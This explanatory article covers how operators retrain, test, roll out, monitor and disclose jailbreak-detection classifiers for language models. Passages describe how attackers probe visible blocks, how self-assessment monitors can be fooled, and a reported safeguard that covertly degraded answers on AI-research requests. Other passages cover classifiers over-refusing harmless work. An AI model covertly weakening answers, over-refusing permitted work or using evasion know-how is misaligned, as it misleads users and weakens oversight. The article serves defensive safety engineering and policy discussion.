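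Anthropic also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the government can test them independently. For models that considerably advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards. These promises give outsiders a chance to find problems, but they are weaker than a gate because Anthropic did not say what result would stop a release.

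Outside testers tend to look for missed attacks, since a dangerous jailbreak is a more impressive finding than a blocked biology question. An operator that wants independent evidence on false positives should ask for it specifically. The operator could give testers both versions of the classifier and let them choose the benign prompts, for example from the work of biologists or programmers.

Anthropic has also held back a classifier system partly because it refused too much. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* reports that Anthropic admitted to "impractically high refusal rates" in tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic said such a system might be safer but not practical to deploy. It then built a version with similar robustness and far fewer refusals. This was in early 2025, when no government order depended on a quick release.

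### Shadow running and staged release

A version that passes the gate can still behave unexpectedly on live traffic. A shadow run, in which the new version processes live requests while the old one still makes the decisions, can reveal this. In the invented service, a one-day run would produce a million pairs of decisions to compare. At the old threshold, the two versions would disagree on about 1,900 benign requests, and staff could read a random sample of 200 of them.

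But in a shadow run, the new version can't score the rest of a conversation once the old version stops it. The run also can't show how users or attackers will respond to the new version's decisions, because those decisions don't affect them yet.

A staged release tests those responses on a small share of users first. The operator might start with 1% of users, then expand to 10% and 50%, checking the results before each increase. In the invented service, the 1% stage covers about 10,000 requests a day, which would produce about 10 false flags at a rate of 0.10%, or 25 at a rate of 0.25%. If the operator paused the release whenever it saw 20 or more false flags in a day, it would catch the higher rate on the first day almost nine times out of ten and would rarely pause at the lower rate.

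The same stage would contain only about two attacks a day, so the operator can quickly see a rise in false positives but not a fall in detection. They have to rely on the test suite to measure detection.

Assigning users at random to the old or new version works better than assigning individual requests. If the operator sent 10% of requests to the new version, an attacker could repeat a blocked prompt until the old version received it. Assigning by user also makes the service more predictable within a session. Attackers can still open several accounts, so an operator fixing a serious vulnerability should move through the rollout stages in hours rather than weeks. The operator can also send suspicious accounts to the new version first.

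Antivirus companies learned the value of staged releases from two faulty updates. Neither involved a retrained model, but both show how a small change to a security product can cause great damage when everyone gets it at once. In April 2010, McAfee released virus definitions that flagged svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. Computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 crashed or restarted repeatedly. McAfee said afterwards that a recent change to its testing had let the faulty update through. The false positive was on one of the most common harmless files in the world, which any benign test set for an antivirus product ought to contain.

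In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the new detection rules expected 21 inputs but its software supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The company's automated check also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the file. Earlier rules had worked because none used the missing input. CrowdStrike later introduced staged deployment for this kind of update and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

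The failed check is a warning to operators of attack classifiers that a test can share the mistake it is supposed to find. Similarly, a test set from the same generator as the training data can lack the same cases. A small first rollout stage protects against some of these mistakes because it works even when nobody predicted them.

Operators of hosted classifiers can undo a bad update more easily than antivirus companies can, because the classifier runs on their own servers and they can switch every user back to the old version within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and someone had to repair them by hand. Switching back doesn't recover the requests that the new classifier wrongly blocked, and some customers' automated jobs may have failed in the meantime.

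### Alarms, appeals and rollback

The operator has to keep checking the classifier after the last rollout stage. In a 2025 report on its safeguards for more dangerous models, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt, and said it would keep monitoring whether they are still sufficient.

The simplest alarm tracks the share of requests that the classifier flags, overall and for each slice. A rise could mean more false positives or more attacks, so staff should read a sample of the flagged requests before changing anything. A fall deserves the same attention, although users are unlikely to complain about it. Rescoring a fixed set of stored benign requests helps separate the causes. If their scores have moved, the classifier or something it depends on has changed. Otherwise, the traffic probably has.

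An alarm that relies on the classifier's own records can fail along with the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms during that period. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

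Even if the classifiers had flagged only one exchange in 100,000, that traffic should have produced more than 1,000 flags. An alarm that went off when no flags appeared could have revealed the problem early, if it got its count of exchanges from another system. The operator can also send a few known attacks through every route into the model each day and alert staff if any of them gets an answer. This tests the whole path, including forgotten settings.

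Appeals give the operator examples of false positives that its tests missed. If 2% of wrongly flagged users in the hypothetical service appealed, the operator would receive about 20 appeals a day at a false positive rate of 0.10% and 50 at a rate of 0.25%. Staff could read all of them and would notice the difference within a day or two. But appeals are a biased sample. People who get a slightly weaker answer through fallback are less likely to complain than people who get a refusal, and many will go elsewhere.

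If the operator automatically added every appealed request to its benign training data, an attacker could teach the classifier to pass a new technique by appealing often enough. A member of staff should therefore label each appeal before the operator uses it in training or in the stored set for resetting the threshold. Users benefit more from a quick decision than a detailed one, because most blocked work can't wait a week.

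The operator should decide before the release what would trigger a rollback, who can order it and how quickly it must happen. It needs to keep the old version running or ready to start, together with its threshold and any conversion table for its scores, because restoring the old classifier with the new threshold would create another untested combination. Sangfor can discard a bad update without carrying anything over to the next one because, as Ming and colleagues explain, it trains every version from the base model.

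Rolling back also brings back the weakness that prompted the retraining, and by then more attackers may know about it. If the new version produces too many false positives, raising its threshold will often be safer than restoring the old version, because it keeps most of the improvement in detection. A full rollback makes more sense when the new version has stopped detecting a class of older attacks, or when it fails in a way that nobody understands. A narrow rule against the new attack can then give some protection while the operator investigates.

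### Looking for missed attacks after release

Users complain about false positives, but a successful attacker has no reason to report a miss. The operator has to look for misses itself, usually with a second system that reviews conversations the classifier has passed. This system can be slower than the classifier because the user doesn't have to wait for it.

Anthropic described one such system, called self-assessment, in October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. Its assessment can include the type of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused the request. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything. The system has run since June on a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model since Fable 5.

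On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 1% for self-assessment. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it excludes any attack that classifier missed. The true detection rate could be considerably lower, especially for new techniques.

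A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking but can be acceptable for a background search. Suppose the invented service ran a similar system in the background, and each request counted as one conversation. The retrained classifier misses about 17 attacks a day after the threshold reset. With a detection rate of 78%, the background system would flag about 13 of them and 10,000 benign conversations. Staff who read 200 randomly chosen flags a day would find a missed attack about once every four days.

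Staff could do much better by first reading the high-priority flagged conversations that the attack classifier passed and the model answered, which are the most likely to contain a damaging miss. They could also group similar conversations and read a few from each group, since a working technique tends to appear more than once. When they find a new technique, they can search stored traffic for other uses of it and add the examples to the test suite.

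Self-assessment may be weakest against the attacks the operator most wants to find. A prompt that gets Claude to treat a harmful request as legitimate may also get it to rate the conversation as safe. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, particularly when users try to evade it.

Outside researchers can find some of these attacks. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Many reports will probably describe minor tricks that aren't worth blocking, so the operator should rate each report's severity before retraining the classifier again.

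## Telling users what changed

Operators usually deploy a retrained classifier without changing the model name or anything visible in the product. A programmer's daily job that worked yesterday may partly fail today or return slightly worse answers. The cause could be the classifier, the model or a bug in the programmer's own code, and often only the operator can tell which.

### Who needs to know what

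| Reader | What they need | Where they will find it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked user | That a safety system stepped in, which model answered and what to do next | A notice at the moment of the block |
| Developer whose agent stops | A stable code that software can act on, and whether a retry could work | The API response |
| Evaluator whose scores shift | Which model answered each question, and when the classifier changed | API responses, logs and release notes |
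| Regulator | Error rates over time, with enough detail to check them | Periodic reports and confidential submissions |

Most users will only ever read the notice, which has room for two or three sentences. OpenAI's example notice from GPT-5.5 says the system flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing if this seems wrong, and links to a programme for authorised security work. On a separate help page, OpenAI adds that such a message doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation. That sentence would be more useful in the notice. In the invented service, about 93 of every 100 people whose requests the retrained classifier flags have done nothing wrong.

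Developers need something their software can read, such as the category that Anthropic returns with a refusal (for example, "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm"). Anthropic warns developers not to write code that depends on the accompanying explanation, because its wording can change. Anthropic also says in its documentation that harmless work can trigger refusals in these three categories.

The refusal fields that Anthropic lists don't include a classifier version. If a developer's cyber refusals double overnight, the developer can't tell from the responses whether the classifier changed or the requests did. Adding a version date would take little work, and attackers would learn little from it that they couldn't learn by resending old prompts.

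According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal in its Managed Agents service ends the agent's turn and leaves the session idle. The refusal counts as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors may keep waiting for an agent that has already stopped.

When a request falls back from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, the API response marks where the switch happened. Later turns that go straight to Opus 4.8 carry no marker, because no model declined them, so an evaluator who counted only markers would credit Fable 5 with some of Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own coding tool, the switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the answer.

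Release notes are the natural place for the date of a change and a sentence on who will notice it. Support pages can describe common mistakes in more detail. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons sometimes flag legitimate requests. It lists Base64 text, git commit hashes (the long codes that identify saved versions of a program) and very long system prompts as possible triggers. It also suggests retrying with the older Sonnet 4 and says vetted researchers can ask about exemptions. An attacker would learn within a few attempts that encoded text can trigger the filters, while a programmer might spend hours before suspecting a commit hash. But the page gives its age only as "over a week ago", so a returning reader can't see what has changed.

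System cards, the long safety documents that companies publish with new models, can include test methods and results, but they describe the safeguards at release. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier three weeks after publishing the model's card. Periodic reports can cover later changes by giving the same error rates, measured the same way, every few months. They could also include how many users appealed and how often the operator agreed with them.

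### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's system card disclosed that Anthropic would limit how useful Claude's answers were when a request was aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. Anthropic would do this by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations in a chosen direction (a steering vector), or using a small set of extra trained weights, rather than by falling back to another model. The card stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage.

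Anthropic's reason was that Claude might speed up other developers building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and critics found it within hours of the launch on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes objections from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would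 still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would affect people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible cyber and biology filters, although they could be frustrating. He objected mainly to the secrecy. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that openly downgraded these requests too.

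Anthropic reversed its decision late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

The change dealt with the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. Lambert praised the speed of the correction but said it did not fully restore trust.

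Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Almost all of that traffic would come from people who build or study AI models. If their requests made up 1% of all traffic, about 3% of those requests would get a weakened answer. Because the limits were hidden, any machine-learning researcher who got a poor answer also had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it, even if the safeguard had not affected them.

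### Whether visible safeguards need more false positives

Anthropic explained why it first chose an invisible safeguard in a statement that Willison reproduces. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

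This argument is partly sound. An attacker who sees a block knows at once that the prompt has failed, and automated methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking use that signal to improve the next attempt. Hiding the intervention makes the signal noisier. Suppose a hidden safeguard cuts the share of generated programs that work from 80% to 60%. An attacker who knows the normal rate would need about 30 attempts to be reasonably sure of the difference, but only one if the system displayed a notice. A search that takes thousands of steps would then require far more attempts.

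Better probing can also lead to more false positives. In the invented service with the reset threshold, the retrained classifier catches about 91% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.10%. If visible blocks helped attackers lower their average score by 0.3, detection would fall to about 86%. To restore 91% detection, the operator would have to lower the threshold by the same 0.3, which would raise false flags from about 1,000 to 2,600 a day. The 0.3 shift is a guess, but even a modest shift has a large effect on benign users.

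Whether this justifies hiding the safeguard depends on how much harm each false flag does. The blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user can work around a visible refusal but can't detect a silently weakened answer. With the invented numbers, hiding the safeguard leaves benign users better off only if a hidden false flag does them less than 2.6 times as much harm as a visible one. This seems very unlikely for model training. A researcher who gets a notice can switch to another model within a minute, whereas one who gets subtly worse training code may lose days of work and computing time. The second researcher would also have to suspect the problem, then make those 30 attempts to confirm it.

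Hidden false positives are also hard for the operator to find. Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its best sources of harmless examples for retraining. Based on the 0.03% estimate, the false-positive rate would have been at most about 0.03%, even if every affected request had been harmless. But the estimate doesn't show how many of the affected requests came from developers of competing frontier models. mkotlikov argues that a classifier would struggle to identify those developers, since someone training a small model for their own product uses much the same code for loading data and coordinating several chips.

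The secrecy was least effective against rival AI companies, the people it was meant to stop, because they could easily run 30 comparisons, or thousands, and could already learn from the system card what to look for. Anthropic had also accepted visible blocks in cybersecurity and biology, and it considered misuse of biology dangerous enough to block nearly all questions about it. If visible safeguards were workable there, it's hard to see why model development needed a hidden one, except that the company was short of time.

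Operators can also make probing harder without deceiving anyone. An attacker who starts from prompts the system always refuses will collect many flags, so the operator can slow down or review accounts with an unusual number of them. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, and some honest security researchers also collect many flags, but those researchers can see that something has happened and ask for help.

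Almost no direct evidence shows whether making this safeguard visible raised false positives. Anthropic gave no error rate for either version in its statement. It announced the change on 10 June, with the visible version due to start that week, but suspended Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June.

### What OpenAI and Google tell users

OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026, although apparently not by design. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2 before all versions of its coding tool could display a notice. OpenAI said that only the latest test version of the command-line tool had the message, that the others would follow within days, and that API logs would name the model that had answered. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), an anonymous user describes noticing that the tool had become slower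 and felt different, then finding GPT-5.2 in the logs. This is one person's report, and the user only guessed at the reason for the switch. Logging the model's name would not have revealed Anthropic's hidden safeguard, because the weakened answers still came from Fable 5.

By June, OpenAI's notices were more informative. The GPT-5.6 message about extra safety checks can include an option to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises on its help page that this control won't switch models silently. If the check fails, the user learns only that the content can't be shown.

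If OpenAI's systems flag a lot of an account's activity as risky, the checks may run on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI gives no fixed duration for this because new flags can extend it. A user could therefore see a safety notice on a harmless request because of something they asked days earlier, and could not tell this from the notice's wording.

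API customers face a stricter penalty. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer who temporarily loses access over suspicious traffic receives the error code "cyber_policy". If the customer doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. Customers who need access restored in less than seven days can contact support. Because one user could leave a business without access for a week, this page matters more to developers than any release note.

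OpenAI asks users who report a mistake to send the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. A thumbs-down on a response helps OpenAI improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift account-level checks. Warning emails seem to explain less than these instructions do. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 disputes a warning received after ordinary work on web pages. The reply on OpenAI's forum says that only a manual review could confirm the cause, and directs the user to an appeal form.

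OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is the closest the company has come to admitting that it flags too much. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models and can create friction for benign users. OpenAI describes this as starting conservatively and improving with experience. The detection rate could have risen tenfold only if the earlier safeguards caught less than a tenth of such activity. Harmful requests may instead have become more common, or "potentially harmful" may cover many requests that OpenAI blocks only as a precaution. Without a false-positive rate, users can't tell how much of the increase is ordinary work.

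Google seems to have said less about a change to its Gemini app in late August, though the evidence is weak. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that the app began blocking harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. In the release notes, Google mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's average rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed, but angry users are more likely to leave reviews. The article also cites a red-team report that the filters block too much harmless writing and miss explicit images, but that report was posted on 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show what the update did. The complaints could reflect a retrained classifier, a new threshold or a more cautious model, and Google could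 have said which in the release notes.

### What EU law requires

Two European laws impose duties that seem relevant. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries such as hosting services and platforms, requires yearly public reports on content moderation. Under Article 15, a provider that uses automated tools must describe their purpose and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Small companies are mostly exempt. Article 17 requires hosting services to give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content, or suspend accounts, because the content is illegal or breaks the terms of service. The statement must say whether the provider used automated means and how the user can challenge the decision.

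It's unclear whether these duties cover a safeguard classifier on a chatbot. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that keeps conversations and lets people publish them does this to some extent, and blocking a published conversation would probably count as content moderation. But a classifier that stops a private reply restricts text the model wrote, which the user did not provide. Fallback fits Article 17 even less well, because it leaves the user's content in place and changes only the quality of the answer. Suspending an account over prompts that break the terms fits better, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

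Even where Article 15 applies, a company might comply by reporting only accuracy. In the invented service, retraining lowers accuracy from about 99.90% to 99.75%, so such a report would make the retrained classifier look slightly worse than the old one and omit the rise in detection.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is more exact about performance but covers fewer systems. Instructions for high-risk AI systems must state the accuracy achieved in testing, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people. The information goes to the organisations that use the system, and the public has no right to it. Under a July 2026 amendment, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated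 products.

A general chatbot isn't high-risk by default, and screening prompts for attacks isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 13 could still matter indirectly. If a company builds a high-risk hiring tool on a chatbot model and the model's classifier blocks some applicants' CVs, the company would have to account for the effect on the tool's performance, and would need error rates from the model's operator to do so. The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't clearly require them to include a safeguard's false-positive rate.

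Neither law, then, clearly obliges an operator to tell chatbot users how often a retrained classifier is wrong.

### A notice for the invented service

Suppose the operator of the invented service releases the retrained classifier as an emergency exception. The operator keeps the old threshold for 14 days and sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Before release, it tested both versions on 1,000 attacks and 100,000 benign requests, of which 25,000 were about code.

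The operator can publish the overall detection rate but should keep the rates for each technique private. From an overall rate of 95%, attackers can infer that about one test attack in 20 gets through, but not which one. With separate rates, they could see which technique is most likely to work. They could also infer from the false-positive rate for code that the new attack resembles programming, but they can learn that from the blocks themselves, and programmers need the rate to plan their work. The notice should also say that its false positives include harmless requests the operator blocks on purpose, so that readers can compare it with later notices.

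> **Change to our attack classifier, 3 March.** The service now uses a retrained attack classifier, in response to a new way of getting past the old one. The main model has not changed, but the classifier now sends some harmless requests to a less capable model, and a label on each reply names the model that wrote it. In tests, the new classifier catches 95% of 1,000 attacks, up from 80%, and flags 0.25% of 100,000 harmless requests, up from 0.10%. These figures include harmless requests that the service blocks as a precaution. Programmers are the most affected. The new classifier flags 0.70% of the 25,000 harmless requests about code, up from 0.10%, so a coding session with 100 requests now has up to a 50% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with about 10% before. Tests found no increase for other subjects as a whole. This setting ends on 17 March, and the service will post any extension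 here with a reason. After the setting ends, the service expects to catch about 91% of attacks and wrongly flag about 0.10% of all harmless requests and 0.29% of those about code. You can appeal by selecting "This was a mistake" on the label or sending the request ID to support. A member of staff will reply within one working day, and the appeal will not count against your account. The service is withholding the attack method, the test prompts, the classifier's threshold and its detection rate for each type of attack, because these would help people repeat the attack or find another gap. Independent testers have received them in confidence, and the service will review by 1 June whether it can safely publish a description of the method.
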